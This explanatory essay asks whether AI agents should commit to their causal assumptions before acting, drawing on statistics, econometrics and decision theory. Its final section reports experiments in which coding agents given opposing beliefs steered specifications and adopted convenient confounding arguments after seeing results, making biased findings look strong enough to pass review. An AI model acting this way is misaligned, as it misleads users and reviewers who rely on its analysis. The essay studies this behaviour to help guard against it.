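# Should AI agents commit to their causal assumptions before acting?

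## What does it mean for an AI agent to commit to its causal assumptions?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, now usually using a large language model (LLM) to reason. To choose an action, it needs some view of what the action will cause, and past records alone seldom supply one. For example, customers who receive discounts may renew less often because discounts put them off, or because the company sends discounts to people who were leaving anyway. *CauProphet* (2026), which describes an agent that builds up causal knowledge from experience, makes the general point that an agent acting for a user has to distinguish the associations it observes from the changes its own actions would cause.

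A causal assumption fills the gap between the two. It is a claim about cause and effect that the data at hand cannot settle. An agent commits to its causal assumptions by stating them at a fixed time and accepting a rule, called a lock, against changing them afterwards. The case for a lock starts from the suspicion that an agent that can pick its assumptions after seeing which action each one favours can find a respectable justification for nearly any action, including the one that it, or the person who deployed it, already preferred. Scientists have long had the same suspicion about their own work, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

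### One table, two answers

Suppose a subscription company has an agent that decides whether to send customers a discount before their renewal date. The agent has records of 1,000 past customers, half of whom got the discount. The company also recorded whether each customer was active, meaning they used the service regularly.

| | Active customers who renewed | Inactive customers who renewed | All customers who renewed |
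|---|---|---|---|
| With the discount | 90 of 100 (90%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Without the discount | 340 of 400 (85%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

The discount goes with a renewal rate 5 points higher among both active and inactive customers, but 25 points lower in the last column, which combines the two groups. This happens because most customers who got the discount were inactive, and inactive customers renew less with or without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) argues that an analyst needs causal knowledge from outside the table to know which column to act on.

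That knowledge takes the form of a causal model, a set of claims about what affects what, used to predict what an action will do. A causal graph shows the model as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. Two graphs are plausible here.

In one case, the company measured activity before making the offer and used it to target the discount, mostly at customers who had become less active. Arrows run from activity to both the discount and renewal. Activity is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the outcome, and the agent must adjust for it by comparing customers with similar levels of activity.

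In the other case, the company measured activity some weeks after the offer, and the discount had changed it. Perhaps the email reminded people of a subscription they could do without. An arrow now runs from the discount to activity, and another from activity to renewal. Activity is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. An agent that wants the total effect must not adjust for activity, because that would remove part of the discount's effect.

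The mathematics makes the difference quite small on paper. Write A for activity, D for the discount and R for renewal. The expression do(D) means that someone sets the discount from outside, instead of letting its usual causes set it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give the standard rule for working out what follows: write the probability of everything as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and then delete the factor for the variable that the action forces. What remains, summed over active and inactive customers, is

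- with activity as a confounder: P(R | do(D)) = Σ P(A) × P(R | A, D)
- with activity as a mediator: P(R | do(D)) = Σ P(A | D) × P(R | A, D)

Only the first term differs. If activity is a confounder, half the customers are active whatever the agent does. Sending the discount to everyone gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% renewals, and sending it to nobody gives 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60%. The discount adds 5 points. If activity is a mediator, the share of active customers depends on the discount: 20% with it and 80% without. The sums are then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% and 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 35% = 75%, so the discount costs 25 points. (Both calculations assume that nothing else confounds the comparison.)

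The table fits both graphs equally well. Pearl calls such structures observationally equivalent, since each can produce any pattern of data that the other can. Even a table of a million customers in the same proportions would not show which graph is correct.

A date stamp on the activity record would help, since a discount cannot change what happened before it. But timing is not a complete test. Pearl's rule for a single variable, the back-door criterion, has two parts: the variable must not be an effect of the action, and adjusting for it must block every misleading path between the action and the outcome (every path that begins with an arrow into the action). A variable recorded before the action can still fail the second part. Suppose activity affects neither the discount nor renewal, but one unrecorded cause affects both activity and who gets the discount, and another affects both activity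 and renewal. Adjusting for activity would then create a misleading association between the discount and renewal. So even with dates, the agent is assuming something about how the company and its customers behave.

An experiment would show which graph is right. If the company assigned the discount by lottery, one graph predicts renewal rates of 65% and 60%, and the other predicts 50% and 75%. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes a method based on questions about interventions whose answers differ between competing graphs. But an agent often has to act before anyone has run the experiment, and its decision then depends on which graph it assumes.

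The agent also has to choose an estimand, which is the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. "Does the discount work?" doesn't specify one, because it could refer to the total effect on renewal across all customers or to the effect with activity held fixed. Under the mediator graph, the total effect is −25 points, but the effect with activity held fixed is +5. (The 30-point difference is the 60-point drop in the share of active customers multiplied by the 50-point gap in renewal between active and inactive ones.) An agent could therefore keep the same graph and still reverse its advice by switching estimands. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) fixed the estimand for its AI analysts in advance for a related reason, since two analysts might otherwise seem to disagree when one had reported a difference in risk and the other an odds ratio.

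### Specification searches and forking paths

The discount agent chooses between two graphs. Real analysts have many more options because they also choose the variables, the sample and the statistical model. A specification is one complete set of these choices. A specification search means trying several specifications and keeping one because of its result.

In his classic critique, *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, the economist Edward Leamer (1983) compared economists to a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. A second farmer credits the shade, and the same data fit both explanations. Leamer wrote that economists were fitting perhaps thousands of models and reporting the ones they found pleasing, which made the usual measures of statistical confidence meaningless.

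Leamer's example was the death penalty. A simple regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each execution deterred about 13 murders. Leamer then examined how much that estimate would change if researchers with different views of crime decided which variables were essential and which they could drop. A researcher who attributes murder to economic hardship could get anything from about 26 murders prevented per execution to about 12 added. Across the five views Leamer tried, the estimates ranged from 28.66 murders prevented per execution to 12.37 added. The estimates ruled out an increase in murders under only two of the five views, both of which treated punishment as essential to the explanation.

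Leamer's main remedy was to report how conclusions change with assumptions, but the lecture also contains an early form of commitment. Before examining the data, researchers should ask what they would do if their favourite estimate had the wrong sign. If that makes them think of a missing variable, they should include it from the start. Economics mostly took a different approach. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) credits the field's later improvement to better research design, which relies less on assumptions.

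Searching also raises the chance of a false positive, a reported effect where there is none. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of one in a single test. If an analyst runs k independent tests, each avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20, and it first exceeds 50% at 14 tests.

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the formula overstates the risk for a given number of tries. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) estimated this risk by simulating common choices researchers make, using 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect for each situation. Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, whereas three independent tests would have given 14%. Adding more participants after a non-significant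 result gave 7.7%, the option of controlling for gender 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions 12.6%. None of these choices would look suspicious alone, but a simulated researcher who used all four found a "significant" effect in 60.7% of samples.

They also produced a false positive with real people. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard a control song. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level when the analysis adjusted for the father's age, but not close to significant without that adjustment. Father's age was one of about a dozen things the researchers had asked about. They had also checked the results after every ten or so participants and dropped a third song from the analysis.

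An analyst who runs only one analysis can still have an inflated false-positive rate, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish a test chosen in advance from one chosen after seeing the data, and both from fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best. They think most researchers do not fish, but look at the data, make choices that seem sensible and run one test. If the data had come out differently, other choices would have seemed just as sensible. Those unrun analyses are the forking paths, and they affect the false-positive rate because it describes what a procedure would do over all the data that might have turned up.

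The discount agent can run into this problem without trying several analyses. It sees 50% against 75%, finds that odd for a discount, notices that the two groups differ in activity, adjusts for it, and recommends sending the discount. Each step is reasonable, but if the raw figures had favoured the discount, the agent would probably never have looked at activity. Leamer described this practice of adding a variable because an estimate had the wrong sign, and doubted that the new estimate deserved the usual trust.

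False positives come from noise, which shrinks as data accumulate. Mistaking a mediator for a confounder, or the reverse, introduces bias that more data will not remove. Leamer formally distinguished the two as sampling uncertainty and misspecification uncertainty, and held that the data contain no information about the size of the second. Committing to a causal graph in advance can stop an agent from exploiting noise or choosing a graph because of the advice it supports, but the graph may still be wrong.

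Researchers lock in their own plans through preregistration, a dated public record of a study made before its results are known. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how the practice spread from clinical trials to psychology and the other social sciences. The American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and social scientists took up preregistration later, in response to findings that would not replicate. A pre-analysis plan, the detailed part of a preregistration, states in advance how the researchers will analyse the data. Vaccaro reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. The pressure for something similar with AI agents comes partly from the low price of analysis. In experiments described in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent completed a full analysis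 in about 15 minutes for about $1.68.

### Four things an agent could lock

"Commit in advance" can mean several things, and proposals for AI agents do not all lock the same one.

| What the agent locks | In the discount case | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal assumptions | Activity came before the offer and decided who got it | How to estimate the effect, and whether to send |
| The analysis | Compare renewal within each activity group, then average the groups by size | What the result means and what to do about it |
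| The decision rule | Send if the discount adds at least 3 points | How to arrive at the estimate |
| The plan of action | Send to every customer on 1 March | Beliefs may change, but the sending may not |

*AgentCBO* (2026) comes closest to locking causal assumptions. Its LLM proposes causal graphs, and a separate procedure uses the accepted graph to choose which experiments to run. The LLM never receives the outcomes of those experiments, so it cannot tailor a graph to them. A component called the Commit Gate controls whether a new graph may replace the old one, so the assumptions can still be revised, which is probably what most people would want.

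In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that works through a randomised experiment in batches. It must commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, but may then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches. Randomisation removes most of the causal guesswork, but the agent could still adjust for a mediator by mistake. A standing rule therefore lets it adjust only for events from before a person entered the experiment, since the treatment may have affected anything later.

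*CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for agents that analyse brain scans, locks both the analysis and a decision rule. After the agent writes a plan, the system freezes it and computes a cryptographic hash of its contents, which would expose any later edit. The reporting standard, also chosen before results appear, determines which checks a finding must pass before the agent may report it as confirmed.

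An agent that commits to only one item can still choose the others to suit its conclusion. If the discount agent has fixed only its 3-point threshold, it can choose a confounder graph that gets the estimate over the threshold. If it has fixed only the graph, it can still try several definitions of "active" and pick the most favourable. If it has fixed only the analysis, it can adjust for activity as promised without ever having said why. Then if someone later finds that the company recorded activity after the offer, that finding contradicts no stated assumption. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) makes drawing out the assumptions a separate step before choosing a method, and leaves the key decisions to the user.

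Committing to a plan of action differs from committing to causal assumptions because a locked plan keeps the agent from adapting to new circumstances. An agent that fixes only its assumptions can still change course when a competitor cuts prices, since the same causal model implies different actions in different circumstances. People who object to commitment because agents must stay flexible often have the plan in mind, and their objection is much weaker against committing to assumptions.

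These locks also have limited reach. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, whether or not anyone built one in. Their main theorems cover only decisions that do not affect the environment, so they don't apply to the discount. Still, they make it easy to imagine an agent that has one causal model in its written commitments but acts on another, unstated one.

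### Motivated reasoning and exploited reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose conclusion is shaped by what the reasoner wants or was rewarded for. It need not involve lying. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to people interpreting ambiguity in their own favor. When several choices are defensible, people persuade themselves that the one that gave the result they wanted was also the right one. An AI agent may or may not want anything, but its training or instructions can bias its conclusions in the same way. Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration. One agent interpreted a negative estimate as a real effect, while another attributed almost the same estimate to confounding.

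An agent with no stake in the answer can also be misled by someone who has one. Suppose a firm that sells discount software falsely tells the agent that the company recorded activity before the offer. The agent reasons correctly from that claim and sends a discount that loses 25 points. Locking the agent's assumptions would keep the false claim out only if it happened before the firm made the claim, and locking them afterwards would preserve the error.

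The last possibility, model exploitation, can happen without a motive or an outsider. Many agents contain a planner, a procedure that searches through possible actions for the one with the best predicted result. If the causal model has errors, the planner will tend to pick actions whose value the model overestimates, because they look better than they are. For example, a discount agent with the confounder graph might consider bigger and more frequent discounts and settle on a weekly half-price offer, because its model has no arrow through which offers could drive customers away. Locking the model does not remove the error, and it lets the planner search against a model that stays fixed.

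## What goes wrong when the causal model is chosen after its advice is known?

An agent that hasn't locked its causal model can search over models, not just over actions as it could with a locked one, and keep whichever model makes its favoured action look best. Its estimate of that action's value will then be too high on average, even if every model it considered is defensible.

### How much choosing inflates an estimate

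Write V(a) for the true value of an action a. The agent's estimate of that value under causal model m is

V̂(a, m) = V(a) + e(a, m)

where e(a, m) is the error that comes from using that model. Suppose the errors average zero, so that an agent picking a model at random would be right on average. An agent that tries k models and keeps the highest estimate also keeps the largest error, so it overestimates the action by the expected maximum of k errors. For independent errors from a standard normal distribution, this is k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability.

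| Models tried | Average inflation, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few models the agent tries. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, choosing the most favorable of ten models makes a worthless action look as if it adds about 6 points, twice the threshold the discount agent used. This also distorts comparisons between actions, because a rival action assessed under only one model would have to be 1.54 standard deviations better to look equal on average.

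In practice, an agent's candidate models have correlated errors, because the agent fits them to the same data and gives them many of the same arrows. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part that all the models share and a part specific to that model. Choosing among the models inflates the estimate only through the specific part, so the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times the figure in the table. For ten models, it falls from 1.54 to 0.77 when ρ is 0.75, and to 0.49 when ρ is 0.9. The shared part stays in the estimate whichever model the agent picks, so ten models may agree because they share the same error.

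*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem for choices among actions. A decision-maker who picks the action with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. The disappointment shrinks when the actions' true values lie further apart, because errors then seldom change which action ranks first. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation figures. It doesn't apply to choosing among models for a single action, since all the estimates concern the same true value. An agent that can choose both the action and the model has more estimates to pick from. Four equally good actions under five models give 20 estimates, with an inflation of 1.87 if the errors are independent.

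In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision-maker moves each estimate towards what seemed likely beforehand, and moves it further when the estimates are noisier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the whole set of alternatives to estimate how far to move them. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the right correction halves each estimate's distance from the prior average and removes the expected disappointment.

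The remedy is harder to apply to models. Suppose an agent tries ten models on one action and reports only the highest estimate. A reader who halves it still overestimates the action's value by 0.77 standard deviations, because the reader never saw the other nine estimates, which were also evidence about that action. To correct for this, the reader would need to see all ten estimates, or at least know that there were ten.

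### Choosing the graph with the best prediction

So far the errors have been random numbers. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) shows how they can arise when the candidates are causal graphs. In this model of politics, a narrative is a causal graph that links a policy to an outcome through other variables the narrator selects. People fit each graph to accurate long-run data, use it to predict each policy's payoff, and adopt the graph-policy pair with the highest predicted payoff.

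In Eliaz and Spiegler's main example, a country must choose between a hawkish and a dovish policy towards a hostile regime that it hopes will fall. The policy doesn't affect whether the regime falls, which happens half the time. A third variable, nationalism in the rival country, is strong only when the policy was hawkish and the regime survived. Here are 400 imaginary episodes that fit this description, half of them with a hawkish policy.

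| | Regime fell | Regime survived |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish policy, weak nationalism | 100 | 0 |
| Hawkish policy, strong nationalism | 0 | 100 |
| Dovish policy, weak nationalism | 100 | 100 |

In one causal graph, policy affects nationalism, which in turn affects whether the regime falls. Nationalism was always weak under a dovish policy, and the regime fell in 200 of the 300 episodes with weak nationalism, so the graph predicts that a dovish policy brings the regime down 67% of the time. A hawkish policy leaves nationalism weak only half the time, so the predicted rate is 33%.

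The other graph, policy → regime ← nationalism, treats nationalism as a circumstance that policy does not affect. Nationalism was weak in 300 of the 400 episodes, and the regime fell whenever nationalism was weak and the policy was hawkish. So this graph predicts that a hawkish policy succeeds 75% of the time.

The true figure is 50% for both policies. Every number used in the two predictions is accurate, but each graph is wrong because it leaves out an arrow. The lever graph has no direct arrow from policy to the regime, and the other has no arrow from policy to nationalism. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables would have given the right answer.

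People who choose by predicted payoff would start with the hawkish pair, at 75% against 67%. But as hawkish episodes become more common, so does strong nationalism, and the hawkish prediction falls while the dovish one rises. If a share α of past policy was hawkish, the predicted chance of success is 1 − α/2 for the hawkish pair and 1/(2 − α) for the dovish pair. The two are equal at α = 2 − √2, or about 59% hawkish, where both are about 71%. Eliaz and Spiegler show that this is the only equilibrium. Both narratives persist there indefinitely, and more data of the same kind would not settle which is right.

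The weak point in Eliaz and Spiegler's model is its assumption that people adopt whichever causal graph is most hopeful. They defend it for voters, who lose almost nothing by a pleasant mistake because one person has so little influence over policy. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes the model's empirical accuracy as contested and cites other work in which voters stick to one causal model. For an AI agent, the assumption may hold without any appeal to psychology, because a program that ranks actions by predicted value and can also vary the graph will find the most hopeful pair of graph and action by searching.

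### How far a causal chain can mislead

*Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019) works out how bad this can get. In the paper, an analyst wants to show that one variable strongly affects another, and may choose the variables in between but may not alter the data. The sample is large enough that sampling noise plays no part.

In the simplest case, the variables x₁ and x₃ are uncorrelated, but the analyst proposes the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃ and fits each link by ordinary regression. The chain then predicts that x₁ and x₃ have a correlation equal to the product of the two link correlations, ρ₁₂ × ρ₂₃. This prediction is wrong because the analyst falsely assumed that x₁ carries no further information about x₃ once x₂ is known.

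The product is limited because x₂ cannot closely track two variables that are uncorrelated with each other. The link correlations must satisfy ρ₁₂² + ρ₂₃² ≤ 1, so their product is at most 1/2. The analyst reaches that limit by choosing x₂ to be an equal mixture of x₁ and x₃.

For longer chains, geometry helps. Treat each variable as a direction in space, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between them. If the true correlation between the first and last variables is r, the angle between them is arccos r. A chain of n variables has n − 1 links, whose angles must add up to at least arccos r. The predicted correlation is the product of the links' cosines. Small angles are best, and because the logarithm of the cosine is concave, the product is largest when all the links are equal. The largest false correlation is therefore

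[cos(arccos r / (n − 1))]^(n−1)

With r = 0 and n = 3, each link covers 45 degrees, and the formula gives 0.5 as before.

| Variables in the chain | Largest prediction if the true correlation is 0 | Largest prediction if the true correlation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

As the chain grows, the limit approaches 1 whatever the true relationship is. A single well-chosen intermediate variable can make a fairly strong negative relationship look positive. Eliaz and colleagues proved that, for almost any data, no other system of one-way regression equations with the same number of variables can exceed this limit, provided the fitted model reproduces each variable's average and spread. They impose this condition because even a lay audience might notice a model that gets those wrong.

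These are worst cases, and to reach them an analyst has to find suitable variables, which isn't hard in a big enough dataset. In World Health Organization data, the correlation between a country's urban population and its rate of liver cancer deaths among men is 0.05. If the analyst puts coal consumption between them, the chain predicts a correlation of 0.43, which the analyst can explain by saying that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. The false correlation stayed modest when Eliaz and colleagues let the analyst choose from only ten candidate variables, but it came close to the limit when there were hundreds.

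Anyone who can compare urban population with cancer deaths directly will quickly see that the coal story is misleading. The trick is most useful when nobody has measured the first and last variables in the chain together. Eliaz and colleagues give the example of a drug company that cannot yet know how a new drug affects ten-year survival. It can measure the drug's effect on various biomarkers, look up how each one relates to survival, and choose the biomarker that makes the drug look best. An agent considering an action that nobody has tried is in a similar position.

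Adjusting for the wrong variable gives the analyst another route. In a single regression with one badly chosen control, an effect of zero can turn into a predicted correlation of almost 1/√2, or 0.71. The control that does this is nearly a mirror image of the supposed cause, with a trace of the outcome mixed in. It may well be something the action itself changed, as a mediator is. (This result drops the condition on spread, and the regression greatly overstates how much the outcome varies, so a simple check would expose it.)

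In all these cases the analyst gains by knowing the correlations before choosing the variables. An agent that had to name its intermediate variables first would lose that advantage only if it did not already know the correlations. Before it opens the data, a language model that has read the medical literature may have a good idea which biomarker would make a drug look better than it is.

### Interpretations offered before and after the data

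One person may also choose the model that another acts on. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who offers an audience an interpretation of facts that both already know. An interpretation is a claim about how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the observed data most probable, whereas Eliaz and Spiegler's voters choose the most hopeful one. The audience's rule sounds like good scientific practice.

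Their example is an investor assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts out thinking that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. In fact, one rate governs all five companies, and on that interpretation the sixth has a 57% chance of success. A persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the forecast to 80%. The observed sequence has a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's interpretation and 1.7% under the true one, so an investor who compares the two on fit will choose the false one. It fits better because the persuader placed the break after seeing where it would help.

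The need to fit the data limits the persuader somewhat. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in a state equals the old belief times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the overall probability of the data. Since the probability of the data in that state is at most 1, the overall probability is at most the old belief divided by the new one. An interpretation that raises a belief from 10% to 50% can therefore give the data a probability of no more than 20%, and an audience whose own interpretation gives the data a higher probability will reject it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that persuasion works best when the truth fits poorly, as it does with long and noisy records. More data can therefore make the problem worse, because it gives the persuader more places to claim that something changed.

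*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) keeps the same audience but makes the persuader offer interpretations before knowing what the audience will observe. When the persuader offers only one interpretation, this requirement effectively limits their influence. The audience's possible later beliefs must average out to its present one, so if one result would raise its confidence, another must lower it.

Commitment is much weaker if the persuader may offer several interpretations. Aina gives the example of a politician, Bob, who wants voters to regard him as the rightful president whatever the reported result. Before the election, he says that the count is 99% accurate. He also spreads a conspiracy theory that officials will report a win only 1% of the time if he is the rightful winner, and will report a win or a loss at random if he isn't. Voters then adopt whichever account better fits the result.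 Aina's probabilities imply the following beliefs.

| What voters have heard | Belief that Bob is the rightful winner, before the result | After a reported win | After a reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate count only | 70% | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| Both accounts | 70% | 99.6% | 82% |
| Both accounts | 30% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The sympathetic voters in the second row become more confident in Bob even when he loses. Sceptical voters turn further against him even when he wins, so the tactic divides the electorate.

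How much commitment limits manipulation depends on the audience's starting belief. With two possible results and a starting belief of 50%, the persuader can still induce any belief after either result, so commitment doesn't limit manipulation at all. With a starting belief of 30%, the persuader can raise it to at most 60% after both results. In another of Aina's examples, a financial adviser earns commission on an investment that pessimistic clients would put only 30% of their money into. An adviser who knew each client's past experience could persuade them all to invest everything by telling each the right story. An adviser who must choose the stories without that knowledge can still earn 74% of the maximum commission on average.

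Two further results are less encouraging. If the persuader can convince the audience that some additional result was possible, even one that never occurs, the persuader can again lead it to any belief. If the audience already has its own interpretation, a persuader who commits in advance to a set of interpretations can do just as well as one who waits to see the data.

Aina's audience is naive because it considers only the interpretations it has heard (and its own, if it has one) and relies entirely on the one that fits best. A Bayesian who gave each interpretation a weight in advance, and updated all the weights together, could not become more confident in Bob after every possible result. But an agent that lists several causal graphs beforehand and later adopts the best-fitting one resembles the naive audience. Locking only the list might constrain the agent very little, so the lock would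 also have to cover how the agent chooses from the list.

### When it pays to demand a plan

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) works out when a person relying on an analyst gains from insisting on a plan. In its model, an analyst reports to a decision-maker, as a drug company reports to a regulator. The analyst knows things the decision-maker doesn't, such as which effects are plausible and which data are likely to be available. The analyst also wants the same decision, such as approval, whatever the results show. After seeing the results, the analyst can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The decision-maker can't tell a hidden result from one that never existed.

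If the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, a plan adds nothing, because the analyst can explain everything after seeing the data and the decision-maker can believe it. If their aims conflict and the analyst sends no message in advance, the decision-maker cannot use the analyst's expertise at all. Once the results are in, the analyst will describe as plausible whichever effects lead to approval. So a plan is valuable when the analyst has both private knowledge and different aims, since it lets the analyst share that knowledge before anyone knows which claims would help.

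Kasy and Spiess illustrate the gain from committing in advance with an experiment at up to ten sites, each of which produces usable data with a probability between 50% and 90%. A trusting decision-maker treats the reported sites as the only ones and applies a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate. Because the analyst leaves out unhelpful sites, the actual rate is close to 50%. A suspicious decision-maker might demand results from all ten sites, but there is only about a 2% chance that all ten produce usable data, so this test hardly ever detects an effect. Choosing a more suitable test helps even without advance commitment. But the best option is to have the analyst name the available sites before seeing any results, and then test exactly those. This keeps the false-positive rate at 5% and detects real effects more often than any other rule with that rate.

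The optimal arrangement lets the analyst choose any valid test, but only before seeing the results. If a result that the test needs is later missing, the decision-maker assumes the worst about it.

The worst-case rule makes effects harder to detect when data go missing for innocent reasons. Kasy and Spiess gave an example based on a real experiment about paying people to press buttons, with two treatments. When the analyst knew that data on both would arrive, the best plan had a 52% chance of detecting an effect. When the two treatments had only a 50% and a 70% chance of producing data, this fell to 32%. Simpler plans that a researcher might realistically write had a 50% and a 26% chance in the same two cases.

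Kasy and Spiess's argument also explains why the optimizer's curse alone is not a reason for a lock. A lone decision-maker with stable preferences has no motive to deceive itself and can correct for the curse by shrinking its estimates. Kasy and Spiess mention that someone whose preferences change over time might still want a plan, but they don't pursue the idea. The case for a lock depends on a gap between what the agent's reasoning favours and what its user wants. Experiments are needed to measure how large that gap is in practice.

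A decision-maker can see much more of an AI agent's analysis than of a drug company's. Kasy and Spiess's model relies on the decision-maker not knowing what the analyst saw. They note that the problem would otherwise be trivial, because the decision-maker could require a full report. A company can record every analysis its AI agent runs, so it is much closer to having a full report than a journal editor has ever been. But even a complete record would leave out the graphs the agent considered and dropped before running anything, and the ones it would have used if the data had looked different.

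## Do AI agents bend their assumptions towards a wanted conclusion?

Researchers tested this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by giving coding agents a dataset and a question and then changing only the prompt. The results depend heavily on whether the bias comes from a user who asks for a particular result, a prompt that only tells the agent what to believe, or a lean from training that no prompt mentions. An agent that finds support because a user told it to is following an instruction, which is a different and less surprising fault than choosing convenient assumptions unasked.

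### Agents given a belief

Miao and colleagues chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria is related to body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, which are short role descriptions in the agent's prompt. For example, one persona wanted tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare, while the other wanted looser laws and thought that it doesn't. Both personas in each pair ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result. Twenty agents worked under each persona, all using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

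Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each. From the second round on, it could see all its earlier results when choosing the next ten specifications. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

In round 1, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between them grew steadily over the rounds, and again when they picked their main findings. On immigration, the two sides' final estimates differed by 0.020 on average. For each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the pro-immigration agents estimated a change in support for welfare that was 2 points more positive. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration researchers was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The agents went well beyond the humans in how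 strong they made their evidence look, as the two sides' z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 among agents and 0.6 among humans.

The agents' logs show that an agent can introduce a causal assumption after seeing a result. The two agents mentioned earlier, which interpreted almost the same negative estimate in opposite ways, had run nearly the same simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took the result at face value, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

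The second agent was right that countries differ in wealth, history and institutions, any of which could affect both immigration and attitudes to welfare. The same concern applied to the first agent's analysis, but that agent had no reason to look for a problem with a result it expected. Whether stable differences between countries are confounders is a question about the causal graph, and both agents could have answered it before fitting anything. Their answer would then have applied regardless of the estimate's sign.

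Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed a methodological review, including some from agents with no stated belief. Among these, comparing countries only with themselves made a positive conclusion somewhat less likely (an odds ratio of 0.75), so the pro-immigration agent's remedy tended to work against the conclusion it favoured. That agent seems to have been reacting to a number it didn't want, without knowing what result its change would produce. This is closer to Gelman and Loken's forking paths than to a deliberate search. The evidence is a single pair of quotations, which illustrates the mechanism but can't show how common it is.

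Other choices did vary with the agents' beliefs. The most influential was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (the foreign-born share of the population) mostly gave negative conclusions, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that a specification used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues catalogued, the more a choice tended to raise the estimate, the more the pro-immigration agents favoured it (a rank correlation of 0.72).

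An agent might know from its training that flows give friendlier results, and then it wouldn't need to see any. Miao and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They shuffled the immigration figures at random among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real relationship, and ran the agents again. The two sides still ended up 0.008 apart. Background knowledge about real immigration data should be of little use on shuffled data, so at least part of the gap probably came from agents following the results as they appeared. (A single shuffle can leave chance patterns that happen to suit one side's habits, so this is not quite proof.)

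The gap persisted in another version, where every agent had to report the same estimand, the average effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support. So it did not come only from agents answering different questions. Miao and colleagues plot this gap without stating its size. Agents could no longer choose the outcome or choose between stocks and flows, but they could still choose which countries and years to include, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use. Causal assumptions enter through those choices, so fixing the estimand alone leaves an agent plenty of room to bend them.

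Reviewers saw little wrong with the results. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, at similar rates for opposing personas. In 31 of a sample of 40, most of the human experts assigned to the analysis found no major error, though the experts often disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are a rough guide. *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a 2026 paper on AI analysts, distinguishes the skill to find the truth from the integrity not to let other pressures decide the answer. Reliable analysis needs both, and Miao and colleagues' agents mostly had the skill. A reviewer who checks only whether an analysis is competent will miss bias in how the agent chose among competent analyses.

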